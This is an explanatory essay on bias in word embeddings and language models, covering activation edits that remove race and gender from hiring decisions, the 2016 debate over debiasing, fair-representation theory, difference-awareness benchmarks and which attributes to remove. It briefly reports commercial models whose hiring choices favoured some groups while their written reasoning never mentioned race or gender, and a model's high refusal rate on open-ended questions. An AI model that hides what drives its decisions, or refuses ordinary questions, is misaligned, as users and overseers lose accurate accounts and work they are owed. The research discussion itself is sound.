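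In a simple version of the test, the instructions worked, and the four open models had gaps of less than 2 percentage points. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared in favour of women over men and Black candidates over white ones. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the race gaps. Commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, showed the same pattern, and their written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

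To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of artificial texts to find a direction u for gender and another for race at each layer. Each direction was the difference between the average vectors for the two groups, adjusted for how much each number normally varies. They then changed every vector v at every layer to

v_new = v − (v · u − b) u

where b is halfway between the two groups' averages along u. If women average 3 along the gender direction and men average 1, every vector gets the value 2. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a simpler edit of this type, which deletes the direction entirely, is a special case of LEACE when the vectors have an average of zero and vary equally and independently in every dimension. Real activations don't, which may be why deleting the direction left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Moving the vectors to the midpoint avoided that.

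The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the résumés had no names but listed membership in an alumni network, from which the models had apparently inferred race. An earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan to erase race from two smaller models cut bias by only about half and transferred poorly to new prompts.

The table shows what the edit did to the models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and to the share of candidates they accepted in the realistic setting.

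| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of knowledge was small except in the smallest model. The changes in acceptance rates are more worrying. Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to the correction of the bias, but that can't account for all of the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. Even if the model had started with 12-point gaps for both race and gender, closing them by raising the less favoured group would have added only 12 points to the overall rate. The edit must also have made this model more lenient for other reasons. After such an edit, an employer would need to check who gets an interview, as well as whether the gap has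 closed.

The edit requires access to a model's internal vectors, so the developer of a commercial model could apply it, but an employer that rents the model can't. Karvonen and Marks tried only to stop gender from affecting the hiring decision, and they note that an edited model might still associate nurses with women.

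## Should a model be blind to gender, or know it and not act on it?

The edit that Karvonen and Marks tested stopped gender from affecting a hiring decision, but may have left the association between nurses and women in the model. Some researchers would call that incomplete. Others would call it the right result, because a model may need the fact that most nurses are women, and developers only need to keep that fact from affecting who gets hired. The disagreement goes back to the summer of 2016, when two teams found similar stereotypes in word embeddings and recommended opposite remedies.

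### Two remedies from 2016

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove gender from every word that isn't gendered by definition. They couldn't know how others would later use the vectors, so they advised erring "on the side of neutrality". They didn't separate flattering associations from insulting ones. Citing psychologists' work on benevolent sexism, they pointed out that linking women with a pleasant word such as "attractive" can still lead to discrimination if it weakens the link between women and "professional". Another researcher, Schmidt, had independently gone further and suggested removing gender from an embedding altogether, but Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted "father" to stay close to "man".

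In a reply headed "Awareness is better than blindness", Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe an AI system as perception followed by action. Debiasing an embedding changes the system's perception by removing the information that most nurses are women. They think the fault lies in how a system acts on that information, such as by marking down a man who applies for a nursing job.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues object to debiasing word embeddings because "eliminating bias is eliminating information". They also doubt that anyone could write a lasting list of what to remove. For example, psychologists have found that people stigmatise mental illness more than physical illness, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found the same pattern in word vectors. Societies disagree about whether that is a prejudice, and they change their minds, but an edited embedding keeps its editors' answer. The researchers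 also expected prejudice to return through proxies, and Gonen and Goldberg's later results on hard debiasing support this prediction.

The passage appears only in the 2016 draft. The main text of the 2017 article by Caliskan and colleagues omits it but keeps the proposal for explicit rules of conduct. Even in the draft, they concede that debiasing "has its place". In Princeton CITP's blog post on the draft, Narayanan described the alternative as a separate component that changes how, or whether, a system acts on what it has learned.

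They use people as their example of knowing a stereotype without acting on it. They cite a 2016 experiment in which people's scores on the Implicit Association Test didn't predict how well they cooperated with others. But they also discuss a field experiment that points the other way, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés, changing only the names. Applicants with names typical of white Americans were 50% more likely to get an interview, though the recruiters presumably knew that they shouldn't choose by race. People can hold a stereotype without acting on it, but they don't always manage to.

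Separating perception from action also requires a step between the two where a developer could put a rule, and many programs built on word vectors had no such step. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues themselves describe a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how close each word lies to pleasant and unpleasant words. Names typical of white Americans lie closer to the pleasant words than names typical of Black Americans do, so replacing one of the former with one of the latter lowers a review's score. The program computes this score directly from the vectors. Its developer could make it skip names, but would first have to notice the problem, and other words could still act as proxies.

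### Uses that need gender

In "My sister drove her husband home because he was tired", a program has to connect "he" with the husband. Hard debiasing leaves this possible because it doesn't remove gender from words that are gendered by definition. The strong version that Prost and colleagues tested makes this impossible because it gives "she" and "he" the same vector. Stereotypes are much less useful for working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse thanked the surgeon because she had stayed late", "she" probably means the surgeon, but a program that relies on the stereotype will pick the nurse.

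A diagnostic program needs some gender associations that aren't part of what words mean. It should use the fact that breast cancer is far more common in women than in men. This association isn't definitional, because men get breast cancer too, but it isn't a prejudice either, so it doesn't clearly fit the distinction between definitional and stereotypical associations. A historian who studies old job advertisements needs even the stereotypes.

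Anyone who investigates discrimination also needs data on gender. To show that a classifier missed female surgeons, De-Arteaga and colleagues needed each person's gender, which they inferred from pronouns. But an auditor can have this information without giving it to the classifier. A company could keep applicants' gender in a separate file that the hiring program can't access, and use it only to compare error rates.

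A program that flags sexist text has to encode stereotypes to recognise them. Word vectors are bad at recognising sexist text. Harald Korneliussen, a reader of Narayanan's post, pointed out that an article complaining about the association between men and programming would probably strengthen that association in any embedding trained on it. The vectors record which words people use together, but not whether the writer was repeating the stereotype or attacking it. This falls well short of the awareness Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had in mind, which included learning explicitly that "prejudice is bad".

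### Removing gender before strangers get the data

The best argument for removing gender from the vectors is that, if it stays, whoever uses them has to prevent gender bias. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) start from a case in which third parties with unknown aims will use a representation, the set of numbers that stands in for each person's data. Those third parties may add no safeguard, but this shouldn't matter if the numbers contain nothing about gender.

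Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, had already proposed a way to build such numbers. They imagine an impartial party, perhaps a regulator, that converts everyone's data into a new form, and vendors who see only the new form. Their program chooses a small set of prototypes, which are typical points in the data, and replaces each person's record with the probabilities of belonging to each prototype. It picks the prototypes by minimising

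L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y

L_z is the gap between the two groups' average probabilities, added up over the prototypes. L_x measures the error in rebuilding the original records from the new ones, and L_y measures the error in predicting some outcome. The three weights A set how much each term counts. Training requires everyone's group label, so someone has to collect data on gender even though the aim is to hide it.

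Suppose there are two prototypes, and that women and men both have an average probability of 0.6 of belonging to the first and 0.4 of belonging to the second. A vendor accepts people with probability 0.9 if they belong to the first prototype and 0.2 if they belong to the second. The acceptance rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 for both sexes, so the decisions satisfy demographic parity even though the vendor didn't aim for it.

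Zemel and colleagues note that this holds because the vendor's rule is linear. As with concept erasure, equal averages don't protect against every rule. If the men's probabilities varied more than the women's, a vendor who accepted only people with a probability above 0.8 for the first prototype could accept many men and no women.

A full guarantee requires the whole distribution of the representation Z to be the same for women and men. Then, for any decision rule f that uses nothing except Z,

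P(f(Z) = 1 | woman) = P(f(Z) = 1 | man)

because f receives the same mix of inputs from each group. Chouldechova and Roth stress that the benefit depends on how completely the associations with the protected attribute really disappear, and the evidence on concept erasure suggests that they rarely disappear completely. With a word embedding, an engineer would have to apply the method one step later, for example to vectors of whole résumés.

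Hardt and colleagues objected that parity may itself be the wrong aim. Under parity, a program that decides whom to invite for prostate checks would have to invite the same share of women as of men. More encouragingly, *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) shows that fair representations help make error rates similar between two groups if the best decision rules for each are close.

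### What no representation can guarantee

Zemel and colleagues hoped that such a representation would make any classification algorithm fair. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that this hope is basically futile, although their results have conditions that matter for the present argument.

A representation that ensures demographic parity on the designer's data may not ensure it when different people apply. Suppose the representation marks people as "high" or "low", and half of the women and half of the men in the designer's data are high. If a job attracts applicants among whom 80% of the men but only 30% of the women are high, an employer who accepts the high ones will violate parity. Lechner and colleagues show that for every rule that doesn't treat everybody alike, there is some population in which the gap between the groups'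 acceptance rates exceeds 0.9. The proof builds this population from members of one group whom the rule accepts and members of the other whom it rejects. Real applicant pools are seldom that lopsided, and parity is achievable if the designer knows the population and it never changes.

Equalized odds is harder because it compares equally qualified people, and the designer of a general representation doesn't know what they will need to be qualified for. A single known task is easy because the designer can include only the answer. If the representation records only whether each person is a qualified nurse, no rule based on it can treat qualified women and qualified men differently.

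With two tasks this stops working. The main theorem assumes that both tasks concern the same population, that their correct answers differ for some people, and that in at least one of them the share of qualified people differs between the groups. Under those conditions, no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also ensure that every rule based on it satisfies equalized odds for both. (There is one exception, which the theorem as stated overlooks. If the second task is the exact reverse of the first, handing over the answer still works.)

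Suppose 40 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men are qualified nurses, and that among both women and men, half of the nurses and half of the others can drive a lorry. A representation that lets a hospital find every nurse and a haulage firm find every driver also lets the haulage firm accept only nurses. The firm would then take 40% of the women who can drive a lorry and 20% of the men who can.

A firm that only wanted good drivers would instead accept all of them and reject everyone else, which satisfies equalized odds. The theorem is therefore a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make data safe even when its user is determined to discriminate. It is much less serious for anyone worried about ordinary users, although ordinary users have imperfect data and their mistakes can still affect some groups more than others.

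A representation cannot guarantee some other definitions of fairness even for one task. Predictive rate parity, for example, requires that accepted women and accepted men are equally likely to be qualified. A user can accept everybody whatever the representation, and that policy meets the definition only if equal shares of women and men are qualified. *Fair Representation* (2021) gives approximate guarantees for several definitions at once when the task is unknown, but its method can satisfy them exactly only if those shares are equal.

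Lechner and colleagues also worked out how adding a feature to a representation affects fairness, which bears directly on the 2016 dispute. An extra feature can only increase a malicious user's scope for discrimination. It can only help a user who is trying to be fair, since it gives them more ways to reach a fair and accurate rule. If the user cares only about accuracy, it can make the result more or less fair. In one of their examples, a program wrongly accepts one person from each group, so the error rates match. Another feature lets it correct one of those mistakes but not the other, which makes it more accurate but less fair. The same feature can reduce unfairness when it is combined with different ones.

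Bolukbasi and colleagues expected careless users, while Caliskan-Islam and colleagues expected conscientious ones. On this analysis, they differed about who would use the information, and neither group was wrong about its effects.

### When instructions to be fair make a model less accurate

Developers of chat models have mostly left gender in the model and trained or instructed it to behave fairly. Such a model may treat groups equally even where they differ, a danger neither team discussed. Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and Anthropic's Claude answered that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) use both examples to argue that researchers had confused distinguishing between groups with discriminating against them. Of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language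 models, they classified 32 as treating any difference between groups as a fault.

They built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four sets are descriptive and cover facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation or when American law allows an employer to consider religion. The other four are normative and depend on values, such as whether there should be special efforts to recruit Black management analysts. In each set, the right answer to 1,000 questions distinguishes between two groups, and the right answer to the other 1,000 treats them alike.

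If A is the number of correct answers to the first 1,000 questions, difference awareness is A/1,000. Contextual awareness is A/(A + W), where W is the number of questions in the second 1,000 on which the model wrongly favoured either group. A model that answered 600 of the first set correctly and wrongly favoured a group in 200 of the second would score 0.6 on difference awareness and 600/800 = 0.75 on contextual awareness. A model that always answered "no difference" would score 0 on difference awareness. Random guessing gives a third on both.

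Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that looked fairest on older benchmarks, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B, scored at least 0.95 there but rarely above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. They then added four debiasing prompts from earlier research to three of the larger models. One prompt, for example, asked for an unbiased answer that doesn't rely on stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. The exception was a set of questions about religious persecution and asylum, perhaps because the prompts made models more willing to grant one group's claim than to refuse both.

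The drop on factual questions is the more informative result, because differences in values can't explain it. A reader who opposes affirmative action would mark many of the "correct" answers to the normative questions wrong, and Wang and colleagues accept that users may reject the values in those sets. They also don't report gender separately from race and religion, and they include no medical questions.

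The prompts removed nothing from the models, so this finding is not evidence against editing vectors. The right answer was available until an instruction about conduct suppressed it. In the terms of the 2016 draft, this was a failure of action rather than perception.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated the normative half with newer models. They compared a plain question with follow-up prompts to reconsider (two requesting an unbiased answer and one only repeating the question) and with a two-stage method, which prompts the model to judge whether group membership matters in the case before it answers. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The first figure in each cell is the share of questions answered correctly when the groups should be distinguished. The second, calculated from the overall accuracy, is the share answered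 correctly when they should be treated alike.

| Subject of the questions | Plain question | After prompts to reconsider | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which assumption is more harmful | 17% / 97% | 1% / 98% | 42% / 96% |
| Which phrase is more harmful | 27% / 92% | 12% / 95% | 44% / 94% |
| Affirmative action by occupation | 77% / 44% | 25% / 91% | 90% / 14% |

In the first two rows, the two-stage method helped the model detect differences with almost no downside. In the third, it mostly made the model favour one group whatever the occupation. At the first stage, the model classified group membership as relevant in 97% of those questions, when it should have done so in half. The prompts to reconsider instead pushed it towards treating everyone alike. Other models didn't always respond this way. The same prompts raised GLM-5.1's score on the harmful phrases question from 13% to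 49%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that difference awareness is present in the models but equal treatment is an easier default. The gains in the first two rows support this. However, they made the models answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, which is not how people normally use such models.

Teaching a model when differences between groups matter can introduce new harms. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, asked Llama-3 8B whether answering a question correctly would require recognising such a difference. It answered yes for 89% of the questions, although that was true of only half. Training it on explanations written by another model improved its judgements but made its own explanations more harmful. For example, when asked whether a Catholic diocese could prefer Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, the original model wrongly but harmlessly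 answered that hiring should depend on qualifications. The retrained model correctly answered yes, but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding.

Pan and colleagues searched for explanations that had got worse and trained the model further on safer versions. Accuracy on equal-treatment questions rose from 11% to 73%, while accuracy where differences mattered stayed at about 65%. The number of worsened explanations fell by 73%, but they had found these explanations among the test questions, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. In a separate trial of 280 open-ended questions on subjects including medicine and law, the share of replies that handled differences appropriately rose from 40% to 78%, and refusals fell from 34% to 3%.

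### Can a system encode gender and not act on it?

A model can sometimes know an attribute and not act on it, as Gemini 3.6 Flash did with the Chilean surnames when it had detailed records to judge by. But in the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, an instruction not to discriminate stopped working once the prompts became realistic. An employer who relied on that instruction could not have detected the failure from the models' written reasoning.

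Even if the model works as intended, awareness therefore requires someone to know which decisions gender should not affect and to check the results in actual use. A large company with a legal department might do both, but a lone developer like Google's fictional Tia probably won't do either.

Neutrality requires less of the user and more of the maker, who has to pick the right words and actually remove the gender information. The tests of hard debiasing showed how difficult it is to remove. Labeling an embedding neutral when it still encodes gender could do harm, because a careful user might trust the label and skip the check.

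The choice is also less stark than it was in 2016, because developers no longer have to remove gender for every use at once. A developer can apply an edit like the one by Karvonen and Marks only when the model is judging job applicants, so the same model can still use a patient's sex in a diagnosis. That doesn't help someone who publishes word vectors, because they don't control how the vectors are used. They would do better to publish the original and edited versions together, with test results for both. An employer who chose the edited version would still need a separate record of applicants' gender to check whether the edit had worked.

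## Which attributes should a model not encode, and who decides?

An engineer who publishes an edited embedding has to decide which attributes to remove from it. Researchers have studied gender the most, but word vectors also reflect race, age, religion, illness and social class. Discrimination law is the obvious source for a list of what to remove.

### Three legal lists

The table compares US federal employment law, the UK's Equality Act 2010 and Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The US column combines Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (race, colour, religion, sex and national origin) and later laws on age, disability and genetic information.

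| Characteristic | US federal employment law | UK Equality Act | EU Charter, Article 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Race, colour, ethnic or national origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes, and philosophical belief | Yes, and other belief |
| Disability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Age | From 40 | Any age | Any age |
| Sexual orientation | As part of sex | Yes | Yes |
| Gender reassignment | As part of sex | Yes | Not named |
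| Marriage or civil partnership | No | Yes | No |
| Genetic features | Yes | No | Yes |
| Political opinion | No | Only as a philosophical belief | Yes |
| Language | Only through national origin | Only through race | Yes |
| Social origin, property, birth | No | No | Yes |

A 30-year-old whom an employer rejects as too young may have a claim in Britain but has none under US federal law. Only the EU Charter's list includes anything close to social class. That list is also open-ended, since the Charter bans discrimination on any ground "such as" those it names. But the Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Private employers are mostly subject to other EU laws and national ones, which usually cover fewer characteristics.

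Software built on one embedding may run in all three places, so its makers can't simply adopt their own country's list. A bigger difficulty is that these laws regulate how employers and others treat people and what effects those organizations' rules have, not what a vector contains. An employer doesn't break the law just by using software that encodes sex but ranks women and men fairly.

An employer can also break the law with a rule that doesn't mention sex. Alabama once required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which excluded about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. The US Supreme Court rejected the requirement in 1977 because the state hadn't shown that the job needed it. American lawyers call this disparate impact, and British lawyers call it indirect discrimination. Removing gender from a set of vectors would be no defence if the program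 using them had a similar effect.

Some corrections can be illegal too. Since 1991, US law has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores or use different pass marks based on race or sex. An engineer who closes a gap between women and men by giving them different thresholds could therefore create a legal problem.

### Associations beyond gender

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that names typical of white Americans were linked to pleasant words with an effect size of 1.41, almost as large as the effect for flowers. Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto the line between "minorities" and "whites" in Google's news embedding. The jobs furthest towards "whites" included parliamentarian, legislator and lawyer, and the furthest towards "minorities" were butler, footballer, socialite and crooner.

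First names can reveal several attributes at once. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) used common names to find directions for race, nationality and age as well as gender, and then to reduce those biases.

The stigma of mental illness, which word vectors also reproduce, is a harder case. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues asked, "Who determines whether it should be corrected?" Disability law partly answers this, because it covers many long-term mental illnesses and limits what an employer may do, but it doesn't settle which associations a language system should have. A program that helps a crisis line decide which messages to answer first needs to link "hopeless" with danger to the writer, but a tenant-screening program that linked depression with danger to the neighbours would reproduce a prejudice.

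People with depression, psychiatrists and the company that trains the model might all draw the line between those two associations differently. People with the illness know most about the stigma, and psychiatrists know more about the average risks. The company has no special knowledge of either, but only it has access to the vectors.

### Searching without a list of biases

Someone who tests only for familiar biases will miss the others. *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, by Nathaniel Swinger and colleagues, gives the example of an American expert who doesn't think to test for caste and so misses prejudice against people with certain Indian surnames. Their program reduces this risk by finding groups of names and stereotypes automatically.

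It starts with American first names and sorts their vectors into 12 clusters. It also sorts the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories, such as food, jobs and sport. For each category and each cluster of names, it picks the three words with the highest scores on

(X − μ) · (w − A)

where w is the word's vector, X is the average vector of the names in the cluster, μ is the average over all clusters, and A is the average word in the category. In an invented example, "tortillas" has a similarity of 0.20 with one cluster and 0.08 with the average cluster, while the average food word has 0.10 and 0.07. The score is (0.20 − 0.08) − (0.10 − 0.07) = 0.09. Subtracting the second gap matters because some names may be close to food words in general.

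Picking the top three words produces high scores even by chance, so the program repeats the whole selection 10,000 times, each time randomly rotating the names' vectors relative to the words' vectors. A rotation keeps the clusters intact but removes any real alignment between names and words. If the original score is higher than almost all the rotated scores, chance is an unlikely explanation. The program then applies a correction intended to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the associations it reports.

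Nobody gave the program information about race, sex or age, but the clusters reflected all three. In Google's news embedding, people with the names in one cluster were 98% female and born in 1968 on average, and the program matched that cluster with "registered nurse", "homemaker" and "chairwoman". People with the names in another were 70% Hispanic, and the program matched it with words that included "deported" and "illegal immigrant". The program also found a cluster of Israeli names, a category that few American researchers would have thought to specify.

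| Embedding | Significant associations | Crowd agreed with the match | Crowd found it offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe | 442 | 48% | 24% |

The last two columns cover only the 12 strongest categories for each embedding. Swinger and colleagues showed crowdworkers the words and asked which group of names society would stereotypically link with them. Workers chose from about eight groups on average, so agreement by chance would be around 12%. But 63% of the workers who applied had failed a test of whether they could tell the groups of names apart, so the results describe the stereotypes that people familiar with the names recognise.

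Deleting the names from a text wouldn't remove these associations. In the word2vec embedding, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". Swinger and colleagues checked 2,713 combinations of this kind, and 99% followed the pattern expected from the names. The program had chosen all the words for their closeness to the same names, which makes that figure less striking. Still, an applicant's college sport could affect how well a profile matches a job.

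Somebody still has to give the method a list of names. With first names, it found no mainly Asian American cluster, but with surnames it found one that included Yu, Heng and Nakamura. People who are poor or have an illness such as depression don't share typical first names in the way that people of the same generation do, so the method could easily miss biases against them. People also have to judge the results, since associating "synagogue" with Israeli names is much easier to justify than associating "deported" with Hispanic ones.

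### How 218 words came to stand for gender

A team that decides to remove gender from a word embedding still has to decide which words may keep it. Bolukbasi and colleagues listed every word in their vocabulary whose dictionary definition included one of 14 terms, such as "female", "man" or "daughter", and then removed from the list those that weren't clearly gender-specific. They removed "mating" because its definition mentions a male and a female but the word applies to both. They also removed "vest", which the dictionary called a men's undergarment, because people of any gender wear one. They had web search in mind, so when in doubt they treated a word as neutral.

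*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* calls the choice of gender-specific words "partly subjective" and gives three examples of words with exceptions. Some women have beards, men have small amounts of oestrogen, and Reform Jewish congregations recognise female rabbis. The final list of 218 gender-specific words includes "beard" and "estrogen" but not "rabbi". A traditional Orthodox congregation might well consider "rabbi" a male word by definition, so treating it as neutral takes a side in a religious dispute.

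The list also includes "housewife", "handyman", "maid" and "feminism". Hard debiasing leaves the gender component of listed words in place, so any stereotypes attached to these words remain. "Deer" and "lion" are also listed, presumably because their definitions mention the male's antlers or mane. After debiasing, the program's she–he analogies included elephant–lion, because "elephant" had lost its gender component and "lion" had not.

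Readers can find these mistakes because the researchers published the whole list. An engineer who adopts it for another purpose should check it first. A maternity clinic, for instance, might want "nursing" in the sense of breastfeeding to stay linked with women, but a static embedding has only one vector for both breastfeeding and the profession.

### More than two genders

A gender direction built from pairs such as "she" and "he" gives every word a position on one line. The line has no separate place for non-binary people, who don't identify simply as women or men. Its middle doesn't represent them either, since words unrelated to gender, such as "table", are there too. The pronoun "they" is little help because a static embedding gives it a single vector, which mostly reflects its use for groups.

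Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote their algorithm for sets of any size and for more than one direction, partly so that it could handle race and religion. Using only female–male pairs was a choice that simplified the measurements, not a mathematical requirement. But adding a third gender category would require words that reliably refer to non-binary people, and older text may contain too few of them to give stable vectors.

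The law is also unsettled on this point. None of the three lists names non-binary people. In 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled that firing someone for being transgender is sex discrimination. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, while transgender people are protected separately under the characteristic of gender reassignment.

Treating gender as two groups can also hide differences within each group. *Are You Man Enough?* (2021) examined this using the same online biographies as *Bias in Bios*. The researchers trained one classifier to predict a person's occupation and another to predict whether the biography used "she" or "he", whose score they used to measure how feminine the writing was. In mostly male occupations, women whose biographies read as more masculine tended to get higher scores for the occupation than other women did.

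Equalizing the results for women and men doesn't necessarily remove this bias. Suppose a woman surgeon with a more masculine biography scores 0.8 and one with a more feminine biography scores 0.4. An employer could lower the threshold for women until the program recognizes equal shares of female and male surgeons, but the woman with the more feminine biography would still score lower. In the study, corrections made after training could eliminate the gap between the sexes without reducing this bias at all. With averaged word embeddings, one method that intervened during training roughly halved the bias, but accuracy fell from 97% to 88%.

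The measure is imperfect because "masculine" writing may partly mean writing about subjects that men more often work on. The researchers tried to allow for this by repeating the analysis with a gender classifier that ignored words related to the occupation. US law already recognizes a similar harm. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled for Ann Hopkins, an accountant denied a partnership after colleagues complained that she wasn't feminine enough, and treated such stereotyping as evidence of sex discrimination. Unlike Hopkins's colleagues, the classifiers favored women who seemed less feminine, but in both cases a woman's prospects depended on how far she conformed to a stereotype.

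### More than one attribute at a time

Separate checks for sex and race can both miss discrimination against people who belong to a particular combination of groups. For example, a program might receive 100 applicants from each of four groups and accept 60 white women, 60 Black men, 40 white men and 40 Black women. Women and men would both have an acceptance rate of 50%, as would Black and white applicants, but Black women would be accepted at only two-thirds the rate of white women.

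In 1976 a US court faced a similar problem when Black women sued General Motors, which had hired white women and Black men. The court refused to let the plaintiffs combine their claims of race and sex discrimination. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw later used the case to argue for what she called intersectionality, the study of how such categories combine.

Swinger and colleagues' program can find some of these combinations because it clusters names without separating race from gender. One cluster, which was 89% female and 48% Black, was closest to family words such as "aunt" and "niece". Another, which was 5% female and 32% Black, was closest to "aggravated robbery". A test that compared only women with men, or only Black names with white ones, would have obscured that difference.

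Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. An auditor who needs about 130 people in each, as in the earlier calculation for surgeons, must find 5,200 people in a single occupation. Auditors will usually have to choose which combinations to test, and reports from the people affected are a sensible place to start.

### Languages in which every noun has a gender

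In Spanish and French, an engineer also has to decide whether to remove grammatical gender, social gender or both. Xiao and Li point out that a method that removes all gender would damage words for people, since "profesor" and "profesora" mean a male and a female teacher. They therefore judged their method on how well it removed grammatical gender from the names of things and preserved the difference between the words in 100 pairs of job titles.

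Grammatical and social gender are hard to separate. Writers in Spanish often associate the moon, a feminine noun, with softness and emotion, and the sun, a masculine noun, with strength. These cultural associations follow the grammatical gender of the nouns. An engineer who removes only grammatical gender from the vectors would leave the associations in place, including a stereotype about women. Removing both would make the vectors represent Spanish literature less accurately. A team in Madrid could reasonably make a different choice from a team in Ohio that is adapting a method designed for English.

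### Four ways to choose an attribute

Lists and dictionaries do not show why an attribute should be included. Four criteria recur in these debates, and the table applies them to sex, age and regional dialect.

| Reason to remove the attribute | Sex | Age | Regional dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law protects it | Yes | Yes, though in the US only from 40 | Rarely, unless it signals ethnic or national origin |
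| The group has a history of subordination | Strong for women | Mixed | Strong for some dialects |
| It is irrelevant to the task | For programming, but not for breast cancer | For most office jobs, but not for dementia | For most jobs, but not for transcribing speech |
| The people affected want it removed | They disagree | Probably depends on the use | Probably depends on the use |

Using the law's list of protected attributes has the advantage that legislatures and courts chose them in public, and people can challenge their choices. But the list would omit most regional dialects, and an employer who rejects a qualified applicant for a Yorkshire accent is being unfair even if no statute mentions accents. The law also allows many uses of protected attributes. Insurers and doctors, for example, may often consider age, so legal protection alone doesn't mean a model should never encode an attribute.

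A history of subordination explains why stereotypes about women matter more than stereotypes about left-handed people. It is also the criterion closest to the one Blodgett and colleagues use. It handles age badly, because older people face prejudice at work but also hold much of the wealth and political power, and most people eventually grow old. It would also offer little protection to a man whom a hiring program marks down for a nursing job. US law does protect him, and in 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof.

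Irrelevance to the task gives the most sensible answers in all three cases, but "relevant" can be taken to mean merely "predictive". An employer might argue that sex is relevant because women take more career breaks on average, or that a regional accent is relevant because customers dislike it. In the first case the employer would be judging a woman by other women's careers, and in the second they would be treating customers' prejudice as a qualification. So an attribute should count as relevant only if the attribute itself affects how well someone can do the job, or how likely they are to have the disease. Even then, the criterion can only be applied to a specific task, and the maker of a general-purpose embedding doesn't have one.

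Asking the people affected can reveal harms that engineers would miss. But people in the same group can disagree. Women might differ on whether "housewife" should keep its gender, and the men in Wang and colleagues' study disliked some mistakes because the mistakes went against stereotypes. Small groups are also easy to outvote, and a company can choose to consult people who will agree with it.

Whether a model should encode an attribute often depends on the model's task, as dialect shows. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that language tools trained on standard text may fail on the language of minority groups. A search engine that doesn't match the northern English word "nowt" with "nothing" will serve some users badly. Giving the two words similar vectors would help those users, and would also make a writer's origins harder to detect. But a transcription program has to distinguish the two words,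 or it will misquote people.

For a system with a known use, relevance to the task is the best starting point for deciding which attributes it should not encode, with the law as a minimum. For a general-purpose embedding, the legal lists of protected attributes are incomplete but a more defensible default than the engineer's own preferences. Neither approach replaces consulting the people affected, who may know of a stereotype that no one else has tested for.

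### Who sets the norms for language?

Joanna Bryson, who had also criticised debiasing, raised a different objection in a July 2016 blog post. Bryson wrote that language has usually changed through fashion and necessity, and sometimes through deliberate efforts by academics, editors or bodies such as the Académie française. If software uses words with edited meanings, people who hear enough of it may start to speak and even think differently. Bryson thought this might bring positive change but asked, "Do we want new norms set now by technology companies?"

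Bryson's objection has become more important since chat models began writing for more than a billion people. In 2016 an edited embedding mostly affected which documents a search returned. Now a company's decision about masculine generics or job stereotypes can directly affect the wording of letters, lessons and news summaries, and most readers can't tell that anyone made such a decision. Bryson preferred using software to measure bias, so that people could decide for themselves how to change their culture.

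One reply is that leaving the vectors alone is also a choice. Google chose to train its 2013 embedding on news articles, so journalists' habits became the default for everyone who downloaded it. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the training method can also strengthen stereotypes. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, including Bryson, warned that companies often stop a system from learning once it is in use, which can preserve old biases long after society's views have changed.

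No version of a model is neutral, but it doesn't follow that every version is equally legitimate. A company that trains on existing text passes on norms that millions of writers helped to form, while one that edits the result substitutes its own judgement on the points it edits. That can be justified, especially where the law already condemns the resulting treatment, but the company then owes the public an explanation. Bolukbasi and colleagues set a good example by publishing their word list, which lets outsiders see oddities such as its treatment of lions. The preferences that shape a modern chat model are spread over many training examples and are much harder for outsiders to inspect.

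Bryson also asked whether the law would regulate such interventions. In Europe and the United States, it instead mostly regulates how organisations use data about people and what happens to those people.

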